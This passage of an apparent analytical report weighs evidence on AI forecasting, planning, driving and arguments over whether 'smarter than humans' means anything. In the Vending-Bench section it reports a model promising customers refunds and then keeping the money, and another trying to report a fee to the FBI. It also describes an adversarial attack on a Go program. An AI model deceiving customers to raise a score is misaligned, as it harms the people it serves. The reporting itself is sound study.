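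The superforecasters had answered their questions only once, in July 2024. The AI systems answered different questions later, and the Institute adjusted the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and had hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to how they normally work. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* adds that about eight people forecast each question, while even a small commission from a client gets at least sixteen. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable, and they mean that the AI systems matched superforecasters who were working under poor conditions.

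Good Judgment also suspected that the models were copying market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for each market question, which is itself a good forecast, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that a forecaster who submitted the market price unchanged would score 70.9, on a scale where 50 is always answering 50 percent and 100 is perfect foresight. The Institute's own basic models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so copying it exactly would have scored higher.

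Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen. After allowing for the number of tests, none did demonstrably better. Cassi's system, at 76.6, and the superforecasters, at 75.6, came closest. But the superforecasters had seen the prices too, and one of them wrote that the market's 36 percent seemed "about right". The objection therefore weakens the claims for both machines and people. Nobody has firmly shown that machines or the best people can beat the market on these questions.

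Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a fairer contest. Its professional forecasters and AI programs (bots) answer the same new questions in the same season, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. Typical questions are how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI will file to sell shares by a certain date. Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professionals, separately combines those of the ten best bots, and compares the two results. In the table, a score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

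| Season | Bot team's score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported the latest of these scores on December 1. Individual bots have been catching up too. Nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in the spring, but only four did in the summer.

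AIs have already done well in a less demanding forecasting contest, the Metaculus Cup. On September 5, 2026, an AI won it for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours building it. Hundreds of people entered, but they were not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and all the questions had answers within four months.

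Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still held, narrowly, in December 2026. No test with live questions and a current human team had shown machines to be meaningfully better than trained people. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's work up to May, explains why earlier claims of parity deserve less weight. Most came from asking models about events that had already happened, and the answers can leak in through search results. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about chance, the bots' scores should now level off near zero instead of pulling ahead over the next few seasons. Two close results are too few to tell whether they are right.

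The machines have caught up in much the way Russell expected. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, from Telling the Future, is by a forecaster who wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters and has since changed his mind. He still thinks AI's judgement is generally worse than ours, but now believes judgement matters less than he had supposed, because people often use it in place of research they have no time to do. An AI agent can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, the agent from Preseen, a company he works with, read Amharic election results in the files of Ethiopia's election board.

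According to the Hindustan Times article, a forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A minister who could not afford a team of superforecasters for every decision could get AI forecasts of roughly the same quality fifty times a day.

### Planning over longer periods

The first evidence for the other half of Russell's case, that machines can look further ahead, came from games. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one in 2016. Since then, no person has seriously challenged the best programs at either game, at least in ordinary play.

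Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The new program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, although it played so oddly that amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a good amateur, learned its method and won 14 games out of 15 against KataGo without a computer's help. A machine can therefore make better decisions than any person against normal opponents and still lose to somebody who has studied it, as opponents in war and business have good reason to do.

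Simulated businesses are a little more like real life. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson of the company Andon Labs, had language models run a vending machine for months of simulated time. The models started with $500 and had to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee of $2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, while the one person who tried it ended with $844. But the model's results varied greatly. In one run it wrongly treated the business as closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

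A later, harder version covers a full year. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000, a record at the time, but Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000. The model had told customers that it would refund them and then kept the money. This was a good decision by the test's measure, the bank balance, though the customers who were promised refunds would disagree.

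The best-known measure of how long a task AI can complete comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to each AI system's successes and failures. In simplified form, the probability that a system completes a task that takes a person time *t* is

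$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The number *h* is the system's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If *β* were 1, a system with a horizon of 12 hours would succeed 80 percent of the time only on tasks of up to 3 hours.

The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and faster after that. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that prediction was much too low.

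METR's tests have not fully kept up with the models. The plausible range for the 12-hour figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite has few long tasks and the model could do most of them. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours; the other times were estimates. Since May, METR has labelled any figure above 16 hours unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities used in AI research were also getting harder to measure.

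This time horizon is different from a planning horizon. A 12-hour task is one that takes a person 12 hours, though the machine may finish it in two, and completing it doesn't require thinking about what will happen next year. METR's figures show that machines can keep a long piece of work on course, which is necessary for carrying out a long plan, but they don't show that machines can foresee distant consequences.

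Work inside companies also appears harder for AI than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle in everyday research are much shorter than the tests suggest. The length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

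### Driving

In 2022 Steven Pinker used driving to argue that it is hard for AI to match people at even one everyday task. He wrote in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, a post by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, that driving has a simple goal and only three things to control, but AI that could do it better than people appeared to be "years if not decades away". Aaronson replied that the best prototypes, such as Waymo's, already seemed very close to human safety, at least for a taxi service in one carefully mapped city.

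Waymo's cars now give more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's analysis, reported in Fortune's "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (November 2026), found that they were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. Deaths are harder to compare because human drivers would be expected to have only about three over that distance, based on the American rate of a little over one per 100 million miles.

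On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways. Several of its cars had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It stopped its driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month it had issued two safety recalls, one of them without a fix, as Carscoops reported in "Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day" (November 2026).

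A driver who almost never hits anyone but doesn't understand a police roadblock can still have an excellent record, because roadblocks are rare. Most people would understand the roadblock at once, but they also crash more. The crash figures matter much more to a passenger choosing a taxi in the city, while the roadblock is more informative about how a machine would cope with a situation unlike any in its records.

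Pinker was right that progress in driving came from "enormous engineering ingenuity specifically directed at the problem". Waymo's success took years of such work, and it is not evidence that a machine that drives well will also be good at running a company.

### Decisions without a clear score

Researchers can compare people with machines only where outcomes are known fairly soon, happen often enough to count and mean much the same to everyone. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from decisions with outcomes such as a crash, a missed court date or a lost game of Go, rather than from foreign policy.

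Evidence from tasks that are easy to score tends to favour machines, because engineers can use the same scores to train them. A system that learns by trial and error needs to know which attempts failed, so machines are likely to do best on the tasks that are easiest to test. METR has some direct evidence of this. The AI agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

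The spring contest at Metaculus gives an idea of how many decisions a fair comparison needs. The margin of error on 99 questions was about 3.6 points either way, and reducing it to one point would take nearly 1,300 questions of the same kind. Countries decide whether to go to war far too rarely to provide that many cases.

Forecasting contests also typically ask only whether something will happen, while a decision-maker needs to know how likely each outcome is given each action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on "if this, then what?" questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts at the Institute thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions.

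Even a correct forecast may not be enough to make a good decision. Suppose a forecaster correctly says that the economy is more likely to be weak if the opposition wins the next election. The reason may be that a weak economy makes voters turn to the opposition, in which case voting for the government won't help the economy. Ideally, researchers would test for cause by running history twice and changing only the election result. The Institute is doing this in Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows. The experiment could show whether machines are worse at judging causes than at ordinary forecasting, but not how well they would judge causes in a real country.

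Long-term policy is harder still to test, because the results take so long to appear. A forecaster at the AI company Mantic, quoted in the Hindustan Times article, thinks people still have the advantage over periods of years, but competent AI forecasters have not existed for long enough to check. This lack of evidence doesn't favour people either, since a minister whose policy takes twenty years to work gets no more feedback than a machine would, and nobody has shown that ministers are good at long-term policy.

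Forecasts about AI suggest that people and machines could fail together. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year, but AI solved one. Good forecasters usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little, which works well while the world changes slowly. Astral Codex Ten reports that experts disagree about whether this habit caused the error or it was one large piece of bad luck. If the habit is to blame, machines that have learned it from people will be least reliable when policy has to deal with something new.

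## Kelly's argument that "smarter than humans" has no meaning

A machine can beat people at Go, or at predicting who will miss a court date, without being smarter than people in general. Kevin Kelly thinks it makes no sense to call a machine smarter than humans in general. He explained why in an April 2017 essay for Backchannel, *Wired*'s online magazine. The essay also appears on his blog, The Technium, as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*.

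1. Intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory, and a mind can have a lot of one and little of another.
2. There is no common scale on which to add these abilities up.
3. Without a common scale, nobody can say that one mind is more intelligent overall than another.
4. Therefore "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

The same essay makes separate claims about whether any mind is general-purpose and whether intelligence has limits.

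Kelly rejects the idea that intelligence runs along a single scale, like loudness, with small animals at the bottom, geniuses near the top and machines about to pass them. He compares this idea to the old ladder of evolution, which rises from fish to reptiles to mammals to people. He prefers a diagram by David Hillis of the University of Texas, in which life branches outward from the centre of a disc and every living species sits on the rim. Bacteria and cockroaches are as highly evolved as people because they too descend from three billion years of successful reproduction. Kelly thinks there is no ladder of intelligence either. If there were, he writes, we should be able to rank the eight animals he lists, including a gorilla, a horse, an octopus and a parrot.

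A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. A calculator excels at arithmetic, and a search engine can store every word on six billion web pages. Each far exceeds people in one respect but falls far short in most others.

These examples support the first step of the argument well. Kelly's point about the ladder of evolution is less helpful, because "equally evolved" refers to length of ancestry rather than ability. Cheetahs and tortoises are equally evolved, but cheetahs are faster. The example of the eight animals also shows less than Kelly suggests. They form 28 pairs, and one pair that nobody can rank is enough to prevent anyone from ranking all eight in a single line. Someone could have no idea whether an octopus is smarter than a parrot and still be sure that a gorilla is smarter than a horse.

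Kelly expects AI to be "extra-human" rather than superhuman. People learned to fly with propellers and fixed wings, which no bird has, and he thinks they will invent ways of thinking that are just as alien. Some of these minds will solve problems that people cannot. He writes that we will want to call them smarter, but that they will really be different, and useful because of that difference. The computer scientist Julian Togelius (2026) takes a similar view in *Complementary Intelligence*. He believes that asking whether humans or machines are "more intelligent" actively harms our understanding of both, though that would not show that the question has no answer.

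At the end of the essay, Kelly admits that he could be wrong, since somebody might discover a universal metric for intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. If a new measurement could show that a machine was smarter than people, then the phrase already means something, and we just lack a way to check it. People knew that fire was hotter than ice long before anyone had a thermometer. Kelly confuses meaning with measurement again when he discusses complexity. He points out that nobody has a good way to measure whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747, but the question still has a meaning.

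### Adding up the scores

Suppose a human scores 5 out of 10 for memory, 8 for planning and 8 for social skill, while a machine scores 10, 9 and 4. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Neither dominates here, because the machine scores higher on memory and planning but lower on social skill.

Anyone who wants an overall winner has to combine the scores into one number, a composite score. The usual method is a weighted average,

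$$S = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + w_3 x_3$$

where the *x*'s are the scores for memory, planning and social skill, and the weights *w* add up to 1. The table gives the results for two sets of weights and two other methods, and adds a later machine with better social skills.

| Method | Human (5, 8, 8) | Machine (10, 9, 4) | Later machine (10, 9, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 7 | 7.67 | 9.33 |
| Weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
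| Multiply the scores | 320 | 360 | 810 |
| Take the lowest score | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The first machine scores higher than the human under two of the methods and lower under the other two. None of the methods is obviously wrong. Taking the lowest score, for instance, makes sense if one serious weakness is enough to cause failure, as it would be for a diplomat who was excellent at planning but insulted people.

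With a weighted average, the machine scores higher than the human whenever 5*w*₁ + *w*₂ is greater than 4*w*₃. If memory and planning have equal weight, the human scores higher once social skill has more than three-sevenths of the total weight, or about 43 percent. If the weights were picked at random, the machine would score higher about 64 percent of the time, but there is no reason to think that random weights are the right ones.

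The later machine has no such problem. It dominates the human, so it wins by at least one point whatever the weights are.

Scores out of ten also hide a problem with units. Hedden and Nebel discuss it in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, which is about how to combine dimensions measured on different types of scale. We can measure memory by counting the digits someone recalls, and ten digits are twice as many as five. But perhaps we can only rank people on social skill. In that case the machine's 4 only means that it ranks below the human, who has an 8, and a 1 would express this just as well. Replacing the 4 with a 1 lowers the machine's equal-weight average from 7.67 to 6.67, so the human wins, although neither one's abilities have changed.

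We could avoid both weights and units by counting the abilities on which each side is ahead. The machine then wins by two to one. But with more than two systems, counting can fail to identify a smartest one. Suppose we score three systems on memory, planning and social skill, in that order. A scores 9, 6 and 3, B scores 6, 3 and 9, and C scores 3, 9 and 6. A beats B on memory and planning, B beats C on memory and social skill, and C beats A on planning and social skill, so no system beats both of the others.

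### A vague word is not a meaningless one

Many ordinary words have the same problem. Health involves the heart, the eyes, the joints and much else, and no formula fixes how much each counts. Philosophers call words like "healthy" multidimensional adjectives. In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) compare the dimensions to voters in an election. People can be ranked on each dimension of health, much as each voter ranks the candidates, and the separate rankings have to be combined into one.

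The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting method can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions when there are at least three candidates. A version of his theorem applies to combining dimensions into an overall ranking, so any method must give up at least one condition. One option is to give up ranking every pair, which leaves only dominance. Another is to accept circular rankings, which counting dimensions can produce. A third is to assume that scores on different dimensions are comparable, which makes weighted averages possible. D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that several ways of combining the dimensions will often be acceptable, so comparisons such as "healthier" are often vague.

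Vague words still have clear cases. We may not be able to say whether someone with asthma is healthier than someone with a bad back, but a marathon runner is healthier than a man dying of heart failure, even if the man has better eyesight.

"Smarter" can work in the same way. Suppose the machine's social skill improves from 4 to 7, still below the human's 8. The machine doesn't dominate the human, but it has the higher average under any weights that give social skill less than half of the total. Most people would readily call this machine smarter than the human. They would also say that a person is smarter than a squirrel, even though squirrels are better at remembering where they buried acorns. The third step of Kelly's argument is therefore wrong, because the lack of a common scale leaves only some comparisons without a clear answer.

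In *The Case for Comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020) argue for a much stronger claim: whenever two things have a property at all, one has it at least as much as the other. If they are right, any person and any intelligent machine are comparable in intelligence, contrary to Kelly's conclusion. Scholars who study the meaning of comparatives widely assume this principle, but many philosophers reject it, as Dorr and colleagues note in a companion paper.

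Most of the opposition comes from ethics, where people often think that two things can be good in such different ways that neither is better and they aren't equal. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) responds to one group of arguments against this view, which assume that if one thing is good and another is not, the first must be better. The equivalent for intelligence would be that anything intelligent is more intelligent than anything that isn't. This becomes less plausible when one tries to say exactly where "intelligent" begins.

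Even if Dorr and colleagues are right, their principle doesn't settle which of two minds is smarter. Every method in the table puts either the human or the first machine ahead, so one is at least as smart as the other under every method, but which one depends on the method. Kelly could therefore be wrong that "smarter than humans" has no meaning and still be right that, for many pairs of minds, arguing about which is smarter is a waste of time.

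### When one side is ahead on everything

The computer scientist Ed Felten replied to Kelly within months in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). He had no firm opinion on whether intelligence has many dimensions, but said it was simply incorrect to conclude from this that "smarter than humans" is meaningless.

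Felten's example was playing center field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power, among other skills. Every major league center fielder is far better at it than Felten because each of them is much better than he is at every one of those skills. In the same way, one mind could be more intelligent than another by being better in every dimension. A reader objected in a comment on the post that we know what skills a center fielder needs and can measure them, and asked whether we know intelligence nearly as well. This is a good objection to anyone who says that a particular machine has passed us in every dimension, but it doesn't show that no machine could.

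Kelly might still say that dominance hardly ever happens. Suppose a machine and a human are equally likely to be ahead on each ability, and that the results are independent, like coin tosses. The chance that the machine is ahead on all ten of ten abilities is then 1 in 1,024, and each additional ability halves it. In September 2025 Kelly asked ChatGPT to help him list the elements of thought, and he published the list in The Technium's *The Periodic Table of Cognition*. It has 49 entries, and he suspects that many overlap and many others are missing. With 49 independent abilities, the chance of being ahead on all of them is about 1 in 563 trillion.

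The odds are very different if the machine's leads are correlated. Suppose eleven random numbers are drawn independently from the same distribution, one for each of ten abilities and one shared by all of them. The machine's lead on each ability is that ability's number minus the shared number, so any two leads have a correlation of 0.5. The machine is ahead on all ten only if the shared number is the smallest of the eleven, which happens one time in 11.

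| Number of abilities | Independent | Correlation of 0.5 | Perfect correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 2 |
| 49 | 1 in 563 trillion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2 |

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists capture this with a statistical factor called g. Machines may not follow this pattern. If more computing power improves most of a machine's abilities at once, its leads will be correlated and dominance will be fairly common. If improving one ability usually harms another, as Kelly believes, dominance will be even rarer than in the first column.

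The coin-tossing calculation also assumes that the machine is no better than the human on average. A machine with a 99 percent chance of being ahead on each of ten independent abilities would be ahead on all ten about 90 percent of the time. The calculation treats machines as if they were chosen at random, but engineers look for a machine's weaknesses and try to fix them, while human abilities change very little from one decade to the next. Felten expected machines to pass people gradually, on more and more dimensions. In the meantime neither side would dominate, perhaps for many years, but this would not be evidence that dominance was impossible.

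Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires slightly less than dominance, because the machine has to greatly exceed people only in "virtually all" domains. In the coin-tossing example, this weaker requirement is much easier to meet. The chance of being ahead on at least nine abilities out of ten is about 1 in 93, eleven times the chance of being ahead on all ten. The definition needs no weights, but it needs a list of domains, and the result can depend on how we draw up that list. The first machine in the example is ahead on two abilities out of three. If we split social skill into persuasion, teamwork, reading emotions and telling jokes, and the human is better at all four, the machine is ahead on only two out of six.

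Kelly also argued against dominance by comparing AI with physical machines. Machines as a class have long been able to run faster, lift more and cut more precisely than any person, he wrote, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. That is a fair description of cranes and lathes, but software systems can pass work to one another in a fraction of a second. A machine that scores 10, 9 and 4 could leave its negotiations to another that scores 3, 4 and 9. If the handover worked smoothly, the pair would do as well as the later machine in the table. People who worry about losing control to machines have little reason to care whether they lose it to one machine or two.

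### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a more careful version of Kelly's view. They define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information. There are many possible goals and environments, and no natural way to list or weight them. Someone could build a formula that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, but there will always be another that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

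Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that comparing machines to a "human level" makes things worse. People regarded chess as a peak of human intellect until a computer mastered it. The tasks usually listed as measures of intelligence are also ones that suit humans. Humans can't detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and they would quickly fail at almost anything in the deep sea. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare judging a language model by a human list to a dolphin blaming humans for being bad at what dolphins do.

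Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a strange intelligence, meaning that its strengths and weaknesses form a pattern we don't recognise from other people. It may be superhuman in one area and hopeless in another, or mix brilliant insights with silly mistakes in the same area. An image classifier can identify objects correctly under a huge range of conditions but still mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. Critics have often treated such mistakes as proof that the system understands nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which fool nearly everyone but which nobody takes as proof that humans lack intelligence.

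The same reasoning applies to impressive results. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but a high score that indicates broader abilities in people may not indicate them in a machine. This reasoning is sound and also fits KataGo, a Go program that kept losing to an amateur who had learned its weakness. KataGo was still a good player, but its wins hadn't shown that it was good against everyone.

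Their argument weakens the claim that intelligence is growing exponentially more than the claim that one mind is smarter than another, which only requires ranking the two. Measuring exponential growth requires a scale on which doubling means something, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that talk of an intelligence explosion often relies on such a scale. A claim about explosive growth in a particular output, such as the number of working programs a system writes in a day, would not need a scale for intelligence.

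Chilson and Schwitzgebel make some overall comparisons themselves. They write that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". This is a good way to compare things when there is no single correct scale, and it would work for intelligence too. If a machine scored higher than people on almost any plausible metric of intelligence, it would be odd to deny that it was smarter.

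They doubt that this will happen. They argue that as long as machines are built differently from us, we will probably keep some strengths that machines lack. But this forecast doesn't follow from the fact that intelligence has many dimensions. A calculator works nothing like a brain, yet we aren't better than it at any part of arithmetic.

### What Kelly has written since

Kelly has repeated his main point several times since language models became popular. In *Artificial Intelligences, So Far*, a memo he wrote in November 2024 and published on The Technium in 2025, he called intelligence "a radiation" rather than a ladder and placed human minds in a tiny spot at the edge of a galaxy of possible minds. He also wrote that there were no metrics for extra-human intelligence. In his periodic table, he compares intelligence to water, which chemists thought was an element until they split it.

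At the same time, Kelly has become more willing to say where machines are ahead. *Three Modes of Cognition* (2026), on The Technium, divides human-like intelligence into three parts. The first is reasoning from knowledge, at which he thinks language models already greatly exceed people. The second is a sense of how the physical world behaves. He credits this for Waymo's cars driving better than people do, but thinks most AI still lacks the common sense of a five-year-old. The third is learning continuously from experience, which he thinks AI does not do at all. In *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, also on The Technium, he calls language models "superhuman in their grasp of knowledge" but short of intuition and disruptive insight.

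This is consistent with what Kelly wrote in 2017, when he already accepted that machines could beat us in particular dimensions, but it makes his claim that "smarter than humans" has no meaning harder to maintain. He names the abilities that AI still needs before it can replace human workers, and says that the next big jump will probably come when somebody works out continuous learning. If that happened and machines also acquired a better sense of the physical world, they would be ahead of people in all three of his modes. By his own account of intelligence, it would then make sense to call them smarter than humans.

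Kelly also makes such comparisons himself. In *Three Modes of Cognition*, he writes that human workers have kept their jobs because they can learn, "even if not as smart" as the AI agents that might replace them. In *Slop Style*, an essay from November 2026, he says that turning a scientific paper into a good music video requires understanding the science, composing the music, writing rhyming lyrics, choreographing the dancing and directing the camera. Hardly anyone can do all of this, and he calls it "a job for a superhuman".

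Kelly still expects a very different future from Bostrom's. In October 2026 he wrote that in fifty years AI would probably consist of countless small minds, some no smarter than an insect, working together in the background like the organisms in a coral reef. He expects the whole to be more powerful than any of its parts and beyond the control of any company or government, which would offer little comfort to people who fear losing control to machines. In November he added that no AI will ever be as smart as all AIs together, a claim that compares intelligence without a scale for measuring it.

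### Russell and the chimpanzee

Russell partly agrees with Kelly. In his 2019 article he called it "quite meaningless" to compare the intelligence of AlphaGo with that of Google's search engine. In 2022 he wrote that a single scale had some relevance for humans but was "completely inapplicable" to AI. He also thought that direct comparisons with humans would be meaningless by the time machines were capable in every branch of thinking, though such machines would almost certainly be far ahead of us in many of them. But he disagrees with Kelly about what follows, and complains that Kelly's argument would remove every concern about superintelligence at once.

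Russell gives two replies. The first, which Felten also gives, is that a machine could exceed human abilities in all the relevant dimensions, and would then be smarter than a human even by Kelly's standards. Russell regards this as a rather strong assumption and says he doesn't need it.

Russell's other reply is that Kelly's reasoning would also make "smarter than a chimpanzee" meaningless, because people do not surpass chimpanzees in every mental ability. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory, even for sequences of digits. Russell writes that this is "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, since they and many other species survive only because we allow it.

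The chimpanzee is a good counterexample to Kelly's inference, because nearly everyone thinks people are smarter than chimpanzees. Russell also uses it to suggest what might happen to us, but it is weaker for that purpose, because he has switched from asking who is more intelligent to asking who ended up in control. Control also depends on numbers, tools and cooperation, and one unarmed person would probably lose a fight with a chimpanzee.

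The LessWrong forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that the analogy relies on a single case. Chimpanzees are presumably smarter than leopards, but leopards quite often kill them, and chimpanzees have not reshaped the forest to suit themselves. The writer, who claims no expertise, knew of no general pattern of smarter species controlling less smart ones.

Commenters on the post offered an explanation from Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. Henrich argues that people owe their power mainly to copying one another and adding a little in each generation, rather than to raw problem-solving. He describes European explorers who died because they didn't know the techniques that let local people live comfortably in the same places. He also describes isolated groups that became too small and lost the ability to make complex things such as boats. Another commenter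 quoted the writer David Chapman, who observes that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees. Chapman adds that the growth in human power since the industrial revolution almost certainly had nothing to do with people being born cleverer.

Being smarter can be a disadvantage in some contests. One commenter gave the example of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who has visibly committed to going straight will beat a rational opponent, whose best response is to swerve. Making that commitment takes no great intelligence. The same commenter noted that safety arguments often draw on chess and Go, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Most dealings between people are repeated and leave room for both sides to gain.

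Machines could still be dangerous. If people rule over chimpanzees because people store knowledge and cooperate in large groups, machines have some worrying advantages. They can already absorb far more text than anyone could read, and we can copy a trained system in minutes, whereas a human expert takes twenty or thirty years to train. Machines also start with what people have written down, which our ancestors had to work out for themselves.

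The difference between people and machines may still be smaller than the one between people and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees pass on very little of what they learn, while people have been building up knowledge for thousands of years. Machines could build it up much faster, but nobody knows whether the extra speed would matter as much as being able to accumulate knowledge at all.

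## Whether any intelligence is general

Steven Pinker argued in a 2022 essay, which appears in Aaronson's *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, that the phrase "general intelligence" has no meaning. He defined intelligence as roughly "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment", so nobody can call a strategy intelligent without knowing the goal and the environment. In basketball, an intelligent strategy for winning is stupid for a team trying to lose, and a strategy that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. Pinker concluded that "there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments". He expected better and better gadgets instead of a superintelligence, and didn't think it mattered whether the best driving program would also be a good babysitter.

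The basketball example shows that no strategy suits every goal, but a coach can change strategies. A good college coach who moved to a professional team would learn the new rules and change tactics, and would also know how to lose if that were the goal. This report uses "general intelligence" to mean this kind of ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. Pinker's argument does not settle how much of this ability a person or a machine can have.

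In his 2017 essay on The Technium, Kelly compares a general mind to a Swiss Army knife, which does many things fairly well but none very well. Engineers cannot optimize everything at once, he writes, so a mind that does everything must be worse than specialists at each task. He thinks human minds are specialized too, for keeping our species alive on this planet. Kelly offers no proof, but other critics believe computer science provides one.

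### The no-free-lunch theorem

According to the no-free-lunch theorem, every method of prediction does equally well on average if all possible worlds count equally. David Wolpert proved the best-known version for machine learning in 1996.

Suppose a forecaster sees whether it rains today and has to predict whether it will rain tomorrow. Each day is either rainy or dry, so there are four possible worlds. One forecaster always predicts that tomorrow will be the same as today, and another always predicts the opposite.

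| Today | Tomorrow | "Same" | "Opposite" | Equal chances | Chances if weather persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Right | Wrong | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 1 | Wrong | Right | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | Wrong | Right | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | Right | Wrong | 0.25 | 0.4 |

If the four worlds are equally likely, each forecaster is right half the time. The only other fixed rules, always predicting rain and always predicting a dry day, are also right half the time. But if weather tends to persist, so that the two unchanging worlds have a probability of 0.4 each and the others 0.1 each, "same" is right 80 percent of the time and "opposite" 20 percent.

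To prove this in general, suppose each of *n* inputs can have any of *k* values, and the forecaster has seen *m* of the inputs. Then *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ worlds fit those observations, and each possible value of an unseen input occurs in exactly one in *k* of them. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with the numbers from 0 to 18. Someone learns that an unknown rule turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and has to guess what it does to 0. Most people would say 0. About 15 quintillion of the rules that fit the three examples turn 0 into 0, but just as many turn it into 1, or 2, or any of the other numbers.

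No intelligence can therefore be general over all possible worlds, but one can be general over worlds with some structure, and the real world has a great deal. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measured structure by how far a computer can compress data. At most one in 512 strings of a given length can be shortened by ten bits or more, because there are too few short programs to produce more. But in most of the real datasets the researchers tried, they could compress the labels to well below their original size.

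Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether different problems have the same kind of structure. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and web page clicks, turned the rows into images, and gave them to neural networks designed for computer vision. The networks predicted well, although the "images" had no spatial pattern. Even untrained language models, with random settings, produced simple sequences far more often than complicated ones. A preference for simple patterns seems to help with very different problems, so one learner can be good at many of them.

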